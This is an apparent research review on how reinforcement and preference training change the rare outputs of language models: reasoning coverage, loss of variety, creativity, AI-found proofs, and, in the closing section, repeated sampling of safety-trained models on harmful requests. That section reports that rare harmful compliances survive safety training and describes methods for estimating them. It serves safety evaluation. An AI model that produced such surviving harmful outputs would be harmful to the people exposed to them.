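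Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with at least a given reliability $\tau$. If $p_i$ is the chance of solving problem $i$ in one attempt and there are $T$ problems, then

$$G(\tau)=\frac{\text{number of problems with }p_i\ge\tau}{T}$$

Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, while another solves half the problems every time and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The reliable model covers half the problems at both $\tau=0.4$ and $\tau=0.8$, while the inconsistent one covers all of them at $\tau=0.4$ and none at $\tau=0.8$.

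Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ:

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Every reliability level has the same weight at $k=1$, but at $k=256$, 92% of the weight falls on reliabilities below 1%. Pass@256 therefore depends almost entirely on whether a model can solve a problem at all, by whatever means.

On five mathematical tasks with test problems unlike the training problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct covered 14.9% of problems at $\tau=0.2$ and 1.1% at $\tau=0.8$. After GRPO training, it covered 22.7% and 12.0%. On the probability task, the untrained model had much higher coverage than the trained one at reliabilities below 1%, but it had lost much of that coverage at 2.5% reliability.

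Cover@τ is a good measure for someone who needs dependable answers, but it discards evidence of rare successes. A valid proof that appears once in 10,000 samples fails any threshold above 0.0001, and so does an equally rare lucky guess. Lowering $\tau$ enough to count the proof also counts the guess. Telling them apart requires either checking the reasoning or using a task on which guessing doesn't work.

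Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, those a model got right less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed questions that looked easy to guess, the base model had valid reasoning for five of six hard problems and the trained model for four of six. The base models also caught up in programming, where a random guess almost never passes a full set of tests. Guessing therefore inflates pass@k on some benchmarks, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

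### Shrinkage first, expansion later?

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, try to reconcile the results by arguing that training first narrows what a model can solve and then, if it goes on long enough, widens it. They consider a model that picks one action $v$ with probability $\pi(v)$. If $A(v)$ is the action's advantage and $\eta$ the learning rate, the expected change in its raw score $z_v$ is

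$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v]=\eta\,\pi(v)\Big[(1-\pi(v))A(v)-\sum_{u\ne v}\pi(u)A(u)\Big]$$

When advantages are measured relative to the model's average reward, the bracket simplifies to $A(v)$. This is the rule Sinha and colleagues analysed, in which each action's update is proportional to its current probability.

Suppose a common action earns a reward of 0.8, a rare one earns 1, and a useless one earns 0. Early on, the average reward is low, so the common action has a positive advantage and its probability rises quickly. The rare action's probability hardly changes because the model almost never picks it. Once the common action dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8, so the common action has almost no advantage, while the rare one has an advantage of about 0.2. Each time the model picks the rare action, that action becomes more likely and the common one less likely, until the rare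 action dominates. Yao and colleagues simulated a three-action setup of this kind and saw both stages.

The second stage requires the rare action to receive a higher reward than the common one. A pass-or-fail checker gives two correct answers the same reward, so once the common one dominates, neither has any advantage and the rare one never catches up. Yao and colleagues note that real rewards are 0 or 1 and argue that other terms in the training algorithm create differences between correct answers, but nothing makes those differences favour the better solution. Their argument fits preference training better, because a reward model can score an excellent answer above a good one, provided it detects the difference.

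Expansion could also be extremely slow. In the same equation, the training time a rare action needs to take over is roughly inversely proportional to the probability it has when the common action becomes dominant. An action with a probability of one in a million at that point would need about 1,000 times as much training as one with a probability of one in 1,000.

Their experiments on language models don't follow a single run through both stages, and mostly test a modified training objective that uses only worse-than-average answers. Ordinary GRPO, their comparison method, matched its starting model's pass@256 on three of five tests, beat it on AIME 2024 and scored lower on MMLU-Pro (90.6%, down from 100%). MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, so any model that keeps varying its choice will get every question right at least once in 256 attempts. The starting model could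 therefore have scored 100% by guessing, while the trained model's lower score means that it kept choosing the same wrong options on some questions.

In Yue and colleagues' runs, pass@256 was still falling after 450 steps, with no sign of a second stage. Yao and colleagues consider a few hundred steps too short and cite another team's work in which much longer training produced new solutions.

### Problems gained and lost during training

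Average pass@k can hide gains on some problems and losses on others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked which problems a model gained and lost the ability to solve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data), sampling eight answers per problem in each epoch.

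After epoch 5, the success rate on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but pass@1 on a separate test set stayed around 72%. Averaged over two harder tests, pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Later training steps in Yue and colleagues' experiments also brought a small gain in pass@1 and a larger loss in pass@k at large k.

Yuan and colleagues call this overtraining. Their explanation starts with eight sampled answers to a problem. If one of the eight is correct, the best simple estimate of the success rate is 1 in 8. A model with that rate would fail 256 times in a row with a probability of about $10^{-15}$, so its pass@256 on the problem is already almost 100%. The estimate is crude, but even a true success rate of 1% gives a pass@256 of 92%. Further updates on such problems can help the model solve them more reliably,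 but they mostly concentrate probability on the solutions it already favours.

The researchers then counted which problems the model could solve at least once in 256 attempts, before training and after epoch 20. They used 976 problems from three tests outside the training data. The starting model solved 711 of these and failed 265.

| Correct answers in the successful set of 256 | Problems gained | Problems lost |
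|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

Sampling luck accounts for some of these changes. A problem with a steady success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of producing no correct answers in 256 samples. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so 152 losses against 38 gains is good evidence of a real net loss. The evidence for real gains is weaker. If a problem's success rate hasn't changed and it has five correct answers in total, the chance that all five fall in the later set is about 3%. Only three of the 38 gains have at least five correct answers.

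Gains were more common early in training. After epoch 2, the model could solve 70 of the 265 problems it had initially failed, although again only three had five or more correct answers. Over six checkpoints, 134 of the 265 became solvable at least once, and 68 stayed solvable for at least two checkpoints in a row. That persistence is less convincing than it looks, because every comparison uses the same initial 256 attempts. If those attempts were unlucky, a problem would look newly solved at successive checkpoints.

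In separate runs, Yuan and colleagues also updated the model only on problems with exactly zero, one, four or eight correct answers out of eight. Updating only on problems with no correct answers raised pass@256 above the starting model's on both of the harder tests. Updating on problems with higher success rates could produce progressively larger declines.

A model can learn from problems on which every sampled answer is wrong, because the updates in this experiment lower the probability of those wrong answers and shift it to other answers, including any rare correct ones. Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect is a smaller risk here, because the wrong answers come from the model itself. The model can also solve many of these problems if given more attempts. With a 5% success rate on a problem, it would fail all eight attempts 66% of the time but almost certainly succeed within 256.

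These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model with a single run per method, and scores on small tests are noisy at large $k$. Yao and colleagues, who started from the same model and trained on the same dataset, measured the starting model's pass@256 on AIME 2025 at 46.7%, while Yuan and colleagues measured it at 53.3%. That difference is two problems out of 30, the same size as the loss that Yuan and colleagues report for GRPO on that test. Yuan and colleagues also found that accepting any boxed answer that matched the key, wherever it appeared in the response, raised the starting model's scores on every test. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning after a short period of training therefore comes from the model learning where to put its answer.

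### Prompts on which the model commits to a wrong answer

Yuan and colleagues traced the damage to updates on problems the model already solves. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, asks which problems suffer it. Zhou sorts prompts by how often the base model gets them right:

- solved easily: more than 60% of the time
- reachable: between 10% and 60%
- boundary: less than 10%, but with at least a 40% chance of one success in 256 attempts, which means a success rate above about 1 in 500
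- out of reach: anything rarer

Training can safely concentrate probability on the model's usual answer to an easy prompt, because that answer is right. On out-of-reach prompts, there are few correct answers to suppress. The risk is greatest on boundary prompts, where the usual answer is wrong and training could suppress the occasional correct one.

If the success rate on a boundary prompt is 1%, a group of eight samples contains no correct answer 92% of the time. At a success rate of 0.2%, this happens 98% of the time. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so when all eight answers are wrong, they all have an advantage of zero. The prompt then contributes no direct update toward either the wrong answers or the rare correct one.

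Meanwhile, updates from other prompts keep changing the same network and making its outputs more predictable. If the model starts giving its usual wrong answer nearly every time before a correct one has appeared often enough to be reinforced, the correct answer can become too rare to recover. On a prompt with a 1% success rate, a model that came to always give the wrong answer would fall from 92% to zero on pass@256, but by only one percentage point on pass@1. Large gains on easier prompts could easily hide that one-point drop in the average pass@1.

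This fits well with Yuan and colleagues' account, in which updates on well-solved problems cause the harm. The mechanism is more convincing than Zhou's measurements. The paper reports an average of 654 lost boundary prompts but only 201 lost prompts of all kinds, and its scores for the base model and one of the training runs match Yue and colleagues' to the decimal. Zhou also assumes that the model commits fully to one answer once the correct one is rare enough, but doesn't derive how rare that is.

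Preference training would change one step of this mechanism. A reward model usually gives eight wrong answers eight different scores, so the group still produces an update, which moves the model towards the highest-scoring wrong answer. DPO likewise needs a preferred answer in every pair, even when both are wrong. On hard problems, a model trained on preferences could therefore settle on a wrong answer sooner than one trained with a checker.

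## Hypotheses, stories and new proofs: human judgement and results on open problems

Benchmarks in mathematics and programming come with an answer key or a set of tests. Neither exists for judging whether a product will sell, a hypothesis is worth years of work or readers will remember a story, so researchers have to ask people to judge the results or wait to see how they turn out. Open problems in mathematics have no known proof, but a computer can check a new one if it is written in a formal language.

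### The best ideas in a large pool

*Ideas are Dimes a Dozen* (Girotra, Meincke and colleagues, 2023) compared 200 GPT-4 ideas for products that students might buy for under $50 with 200 ideas from university students. Online consumers rated how likely they were to buy each product. GPT-4's ideas had a higher average rating and made up 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas.

If the two sources were equally good, each would supply about 20 of the top 40 ideas. But the top 40 of 400 is only the top tenth, and very different distributions can produce the same result there. If the students' ideas follow a bell curve, GPT-4 would supply about 35 of the top 40 whether its ideas averaged one standard deviation better with the same spread or 1.5 standard deviations better with half the spread. With the wider spread, about one in 740 of GPT-4's ideas would be more than four standard deviations above the students'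 average. With the narrower spread, about one in 3.5 million would be. For the students, the rate would be about one in 32,000.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from human experts with ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a blind study involving over 100 researchers in natural language processing. Reviewers rated the system's ideas 5.6 out of 10 for novelty on average, and the experts' ideas 4.8. The system generated about 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 were not duplicates. The ideas a person picked by hand from the system's output were also better than those picked by the system's own ranking, so the quality of the results depended partly on who or what made the selection.

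The duplicates give some sense of what more sampling would bring. If samples are independent, the chance that the next idea is new is roughly

$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of ideas drawn so far and $f_1$ is the number that have appeared exactly once. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. If 40 of the 200 distinct ideas had appeared once each, the next idea would be new about 1% of the time. The estimate says nothing about quality, though. The ideas in that last 1% could be useless, or they could include the best one of all.

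People's first impressions of an idea are also unreliable. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each spend over 100 hours carrying out an assigned idea. Blind reviewers then scored the finished projects. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, which erased the model's earlier lead. Picking the best-rated ideas from a large pool therefore partly selects ideas that raters overestimated, much as a reward model's top scores can be mostly error.

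Judgements of fiction depend a lot on who is judging. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short passages in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers with graduate training in writing strongly preferred passages by human experts to those from prompted chatbots, while ordinary readers were divided. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the readers with graduate training preferred the model's passages. Its earlier training had therefore not permanently prevented it from writing such prose, although the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning restored a lost ability or taught a new one. The split between readers is a problem for preference training because labellers who can't recognise what experts value won't reward it.

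All of these studies compare a finished model with people, not with the same model before preference training. They show how good the finished model's better ideas are, but not whether training made the best ones rarer.

### Many models, the same few answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues studied how similar models' answers are, using 26,000 real queries with no single right answer, such as requests for brainstorming. They sorted the queries into six broad categories and 17 narrower ones. For a subset of 100 queries, they drew 50 answers to each query from each model and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

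Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. They drew 50 metaphors from each of 25 models, and the 1,250 results fell into two main groups, a larger one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

Similarity scores like 0.8 are hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers to the same queries would be. Two metaphors about time share a topic and a format, which raises their score even if the ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the main similarity results. But the clustering around rivers and weavers is easy to see without a score, and earlier studies found similar repetition in jokes and random numbers.

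The similarity between models is more informative because different companies use different preference data. If their models converge on the same metaphor, the cause is probably something they share, such as similar tastes among labellers, overlapping pretraining text, or SFT data generated by another model. Comparing finished models can't separate these causes.

It also can't detect rare answers. A brilliant metaphor with a probability of 1 in 10,000 in every model would have only a 12% chance of appearing among the 1,250 answers.

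Measures of novelty need similar care. *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) used model judges to rate ordinary samples from three open-weight chat models on a scale from 1 to 5. The samples averaged 3.72 for quality, 1.92 for diversity and 1.00 for novelty, the lowest possible score. But the paper defines novelty as distance from answers already sampled from an unmodified model, so ordinary samples could hardly score much higher. The score shows that the samples were typical of the model, but doesn't measure how original a person would find them.

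### Rewarding originality in research proposals

Researchers can also train models directly to produce original ideas. Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, borrow the term "night science" for the loose, intuitive part of research, rather than the orderly testing of hypotheses. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, to write research proposals from the titles of US government research grants.

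In each of up to five steps, the model can search the literature, simulate a debate with other researchers, or reverse an assumption in the field, which is called "spark". It also picks a level of creativity for each step. A search at the lowest level covers the proposal's own terms, and at the highest it covers distant fields. After the last step, language models grade the proposal on its distance from earlier work, its feasibility and its relevance, and the reward is the average of the three grades. Because this reward is a judgement, the experiment is closer to preference training than the experiments with mathematical checkers are.

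One version added a process reward, which scored each step for opening a new direction and for contributing to the final proposal. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter models with two that wrote proposals directly. The win rates are against reference proposals that GPT-5.1 reconstructed from funded projects. The breadth columns give the effective number of categories, out of seven, that the proposals covered.

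| System | Wins on predicted citations | Wins on originality | Breadth of research approaches | Breadth of contribution types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 3.9% | 12.2% | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Trained on final proposals | 29.9% | 56.3% | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| Trained with process reward too | 26.2% | 61.6% | 6.0 | 2.5 |

Training on final proposals made them more original and more varied, so a judged reward doesn't have to reduce the variety of a model's outputs. Using the same reward but controlling creativity only through sampling temperature worked much less well, with 19.8% of wins on originality. Choosing a different kind of step evidently helped more than adding randomness.

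The process reward raised originality further but reduced breadth. Kargupta and colleagues report that the model trained this way chose the "spark" step more often, which may explain both effects. If a model makes the same clever move every time, each proposal can depart from the literature while the proposals become more alike. This model might suit someone who wants one unusual proposal, but it would not suit a funder who wants a broad portfolio.

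They also credit breadth to occasionally replacing the model's chosen step with a random one early in training. They report that removing these swaps reduced breadth by about 0.7 of a category of research approach. But the layout of their results suggests that they compared a model trained with the process reward but no swaps to one trained with swaps but no process reward. Between models that differ only in the swaps, the difference is about 0.06 of a category.

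Models did most of the judging. Two people rated a subset of the proposals, and the model judges agreed with them 77% of the time on impact and 72% on originality. The impact judge was trained to predict which papers get cited more, and it may do worst on ideas that change a field. As with the Olmo 3 stories, a win rate can't show whether the very best proposals became rarer.

### Open problems solved in October and November 2026

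The strongest evidence that finished systems can still produce exceptional outputs comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classes 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. For 42%, there were complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and another 14 had needed repairs.

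One of the papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is infeasible in general to compute even slightly better approximations than the standard ones. Aaronson (2026) published the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, in *The Mathocalypse*. A central tool in this area is a code, which stores information redundantly so that a few random checks can catch errors. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by a strange recursive construction and unlike the codes used in earlier work.

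An output like this was surely improbable beforehand, and it's very far from typical text. Moshkovitz also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. A labeller comparing it with a clear summary of known results might well have preferred the summary. The proof still passed in Lean, which checks whether a proof is correct regardless of its style.

Aaronson describes another result, which settles a question he helped pose in 2007 about whether an ordinary lookup table can help a quantum computer carry out any operation efficiently. The answer was the opposite of what most specialists expected. The model also found a faster way to multiply matrices, using an approach that Aaronson calls completely different from earlier ones.

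However, a valuable proof doesn't have to use a strange method. The release included the first proof that a whole strip of the complex plane contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues rate its originality much lower than its importance because its main contribution, according to the paper, is to make two existing methods compatible. A loss of variety that would eliminate the Unique Games proof could still leave this one.

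Later in October, Anthropic posted an algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. The algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any exponential function, which refutes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), an assumption behind many other results. OpenAI published a similar result. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, so its value is purely theoretical.

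On November 23, both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the 1970s. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two bounds on how large an algebraic circuit for one standard function, the permanent of an $n\times n$ matrix, has to be:

$$\text{Anthropic: } e^{\Omega(\log^{4/3} n)}\qquad\qquad \text{OpenAI: } e^{\Omega(\log^{5/4} n)}$$

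Anthropic's bound is stronger, so the proofs are not identical. When two separately trained systems solve the same old problem within a day, the solution is unlikely to have been a one-in-a-billion accident for either. The same reasoning applies to 3-SAT. The overlap may also mean both companies were working through the same list of famous problems.

### How many attempts the proofs took

The number of attempts each proof took matters for assessing the upper tail. The companies have published some figures on this, but not enough to calculate a success rate per attempt.

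OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. About 9% led to a published result and about 6% to a full solution. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But one agent can receive the same prompt many times. If every problem were equally hard and the model had one attempt at each, a 9% yield would mean a success rate of about 1 in 11 per attempt. With ten attempts at each problem, the rate would be about 1 in 100, and with 100 attempts, about 1 in 1,000. Problems differ greatly in difficulty, so the rates on the hardest ones could be far lower.

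A single attempt is also a search. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly to between 1 and 20 million tokens and between $100 and $1,000. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the core of the algorithm to an internal Claude model that used 14 million output tokens and had no human input. If a model spends 10,000 tokens on each approach, 14 million tokens allow 1,400 tries, and an approach that the model generates only once in 1,000 tries has about a 75% chance of appearing at least once. Long reasoning can therefore recover ideas that would almost never appear in a short answer, as long as the model can tell when an approach is working.

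These figures describe successes. Anthropic's statement doesn't give the number of failed runs, and OpenAI's three-hour average covers its results, not all 4,000 problems. If each failed problem also took about three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per published result.

Some results took much more. OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, used 10,000 agents over 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). If all of them ran the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours. OpenAI also says the result on the zeta function did not come from its standard procedure. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the full Riemann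 hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

How finished attempts were selected is equally unclear. A complete Lean proof identifies a correct attempt almost perfectly, provided the formal statement matches the original problem. But more than half of the October results had no complete Lean proof when OpenAI released them, so those must have been selected some other way. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

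Even so, the proofs rule out the strongest version of the worry, which is that post-training eliminates unprecedented ideas. If it did, no amount of searching would have found the new code in the Unique Games proof.

### First attempts at ordinary research work

Results on more ordinary research work give a different impression. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judge the models by the standards they expect of human work. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

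In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of both. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two that led Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

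Reusing familiar ideas is consistent with training having made unusual ones rarer, but it may also happen because models stop searching too early. A model may be able to produce better ideas than its first but have no signal that the first is inadequate. In mathematics, a failed proof step clearly shows that more work is needed, while a mediocre research plan can look finished. Models also prefer their own output and judge research proposals poorly, which fits this second explanation. These failures of search and selection can hide excellent ideas that a model is still able to produce.

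Epoch's tasks don't separate these explanations, and one organisation's work is a narrow sample of research. The test also grades the work a model submits, not the best of many attempts. The proofs and the Epoch results are therefore compatible. Models can find something nobody had thought of when they have a reliable checker and millions of tokens, but they tend to produce something familiar when they have no checker.

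### The missing comparison

Neither the proofs nor Epoch's study shows what preference training did to the upper tail, because both involve only finished systems. Testing that would require running the same search on the same problems with the model from before preference training. OpenAI reports no such run in its announcement, nor does Anthropic in its statement on 3-SAT, and no such comparison appears to be public.

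The 372 published results don't show whether preference training raised or lowered the number of open problems that OpenAI's model could solve. If preference training had halved that number, the model would have produced about 744 results before it, but the public would still have seen only 372. The earlier version might also have produced almost none, because a model that can't follow instructions for hours or write up a finished argument won't complete many proofs, however varied its ideas are.

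It isn't clear how much preference training the model had received. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says the model's training began on August 28, 2026, and OpenAI published the same model's Navier–Stokes proof on September 8. Eleven days is very short for a full pretraining run, so "training" may refer to a later stage that began from an existing model. Training on verifiable rewards, a better base model or longer reasoning could each account for most of the success.

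OpenAI could afford the comparison. Leech and colleagues estimate a rough cost of $100 to $1,000 per problem, so running an earlier version once on all 4,000 problems would cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Rerunning only the 372 problems that the finished model solved would cost about a tenth as much, but the result would be misleading because it would leave out any problem that only the earlier version could solve.

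## Repeated sampling for rare harmful outputs

A model's typical answers can become much safer while its rare answers stay dangerous, so a fall in the average rate of harm doesn't show whether rare harmful answers became less common. As with rare proofs, measuring this takes many answers to the same prompts, before and after training. Researchers have sampled finished models thousands of times and have compared models before and after training using a few samples, but they have rarely combined the two methods.

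### The most toxic of 25 continuations

Early studies measured toxic language, because a program can score it cheaply. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, collected 100,000 sentence openings from web text and had five language models continue them 25 times each. Perspective API, a commercial classifier, gave each continuation $y$ a score $t(y)$ between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the text is toxic. Expected maximum toxicity averages the worst score over all the openings in a set $P$:

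$$\text{EMT}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\;\max_{1\le i\le 25} t(y_i)$$

Best-of-k can be applied to toxicity instead of quality by taking the highest toxicity score among k continuations of the same opening. For GPT-3, a base model, this score averaged 0.52 on harmless openings, and half of those openings produced at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. For the smaller model GPT-2, further pretraining on non-toxic text cut that share from 48% to 23%, while blocking a list of offensive words cut it only to 43%.

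The classifier makes mistakes, and taking a maximum tends to pick out the largest ones. When the researchers judged 100 GPT-2 texts themselves, they agreed with the classifier 80% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues used the same kind of openings to compare GPT-3 with their preference-trained version. The trained model was less toxic only when the prompt asked for respectful text. Without that instruction the two models were about equally toxic, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, the trained model was much more toxic. The training mostly made the model better at following instructions, including bad ones. Labellers also recorded violent content and harmful advice in responses to customers' own prompts, but these were too rare to show a significant difference between models.

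*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) made a much broader comparison, of 62 models in 17 languages, with ten continuations per prompt. Base models had the highest average toxicity, at 0.281. Instruction-tuned and preference-trained models were both about 0.4 standard deviations lower, and differed from each other by only 0.02 standard deviations. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come with instruction tuning, although the groups contain different model families and the comparison isn't matched.

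Jain and colleagues report similar trends for average and worst-case toxicity, but the two measures sometimes diverge. In the languages with the most training text, the preference-trained GPT-3.5-Turbo had a higher average toxicity than the instruction-tuned Aya101 (0.197 against 0.179), but it produced at least one toxic continuation out of ten for fewer prompts (26% against 34%).

A loss of variety could cause this. Suppose 10% of a model's continuations are toxic. If they are spread evenly over the prompts, 65% of prompts will have at least one toxic continuation among ten. If the ten continuations of each prompt are nearly identical, only 10% of prompts will. A loss of variety can therefore make a worst-of-ten measure look much better without reducing the average amount of harm.

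### Effects on different kinds of harm

Preference training affects other kinds of harm differently from toxic language. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. They used SFT on the preferred answers, then either reinforcement learning with a reward model or DPO. The table shows the average change across the four models, relative to each model before this training.

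| Kind of harm | What the test measured | Overall change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | Most toxic of five continuations | Negligible | SFT raised it slightly, preference training lowered it |
| Stereotypes | Agreement with stereotyped statements | From under 40% to over 80% | SFT |
| Moral errors | Wrong acts that the model called acceptable | From 57% to 38–40% | Both |
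| False answers | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Down by a quarter | SFT |
| Privacy | Revealing details marked as private | Up by 12% | Preference training |

Preference training reduced two of these harms and increased one, while SFT caused most of the worsening in stereotypes and false answers. The toxicity result has a plausible cause in the training data. The classifier labeled 5.7% of the preferred answers toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. In SFT, a model learns to imitate the preferred answers, including the toxic ones. It learns only from the comparisons that the less toxic answer is usually better.

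In the toxicity test, Li and colleagues also measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the models' text. It fell by between 5% and 13% over the whole of training, while the most toxic of five outputs stayed about as toxic as before. This is a small but direct example of a loss of variety without a matching loss of harmful outputs.

However, these tests were unlikely to find rare outputs. For stereotypes, moral errors and false answers, the researchers took one answer at a temperature near zero, which measures only the model's most typical behaviour. Their toxicity test used a temperature of 0.5 and beam search, which keeps the most likely of several candidate texts, so rare continuations would seldom have appeared. The privacy test was also mild, because the model revealed a phone number to the user who had just supplied it.

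The results also depend on the training recipe. Ouyang and colleagues found a small improvement on TruthfulQA after preference training, while Li and colleagues found a clear decline. Results from training on a general preference dataset from 2022 are a poor guide to how current models behave after training on data written specifically for safety.

### Ten thousand answers to each harmful request

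Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled much further into the tail. They used 313 undisguised harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into giving up their bank details. Five open models with safety training answered each request 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. A small model trained as a judge scored how much each answer would help someone with bad intentions, and answers scoring at least 0.75 out of 1 counted as harmful.

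| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the single-attempt test, each model always chose the most likely next token. Four of the five models look almost equally safe on this test, giving harmful answers to between one and five of the 313 requests. With 10,000 attempts, Llama-3.1-8B gives a harmful answer to about four times as many requests as Olmo-3-7B. Safety training had evidently made refusal the usual response in all four models, but left them with very different probabilities of complying.

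A judge that sees 10,000 answers per request can produce false alarms, much as lucky guesses inflate pass@k. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did. The Olmo-3-7B result suggests a lower error rate, because even if all of its 17.9% were false alarms, the judge would be wrong only about once in 50,000 answers. At that rate, false alarms couldn't account for most of the 74.0%. This assumes that the judge is no more error-prone on the other models' refusals, which may be worded differently. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the instructions would work, especially when they come from a model with 1 billion parameters.

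The right-hand column shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, not the share of answers that were harmful. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to each of the 313 requests once in 5,000 tries. It would score about 86% in that column, though only 0.02% of its answers would be harmful. Another model that always complies with one request and always refuses the rest would score 0.3% in both columns, but its average rate of harm would be 16 times higher, so someone who asks each question once would be more likely to get a harmful answer from it.

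The experiment doesn't show how much training shrank the tail, because Angell and colleagues tested no base models. Suppose training had cut the chance of a harmful answer 2,500-fold, from one in two to one in 5,000. The share of such requests with at least one harmful answer among 10,000 answers would fall only from 100% to 86%. The table is good evidence that a substantial harmful tail survives safety training, but it is also compatible with a very large reduction in that tail.

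The survival of rare harmful outputs also fits the theory, because the KL-penalised optimum never removes an answer completely and reinforcement learning doesn't directly penalise answers too rare to appear among its samples.

### Estimating a rare probability with fewer samples

Sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests produces over 3 million answers per model, but still measures the rarest harms poorly. If a request has a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, 10,000 answers will contain about ten harmful ones, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the rate of about 0.05% to 0.18%. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the sample has a 37% chance of containing no harmful answers.

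Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model under test gives answer $y$, and let $b(y)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Instead of sampling from $p$, they sample from a second model $q$ that gives harmful answers much more often, then correct for the difference:

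$$\Pr_{y\sim p}(\text{harm})=\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,b(y)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,b(y_i),\qquad y_i\sim q$$

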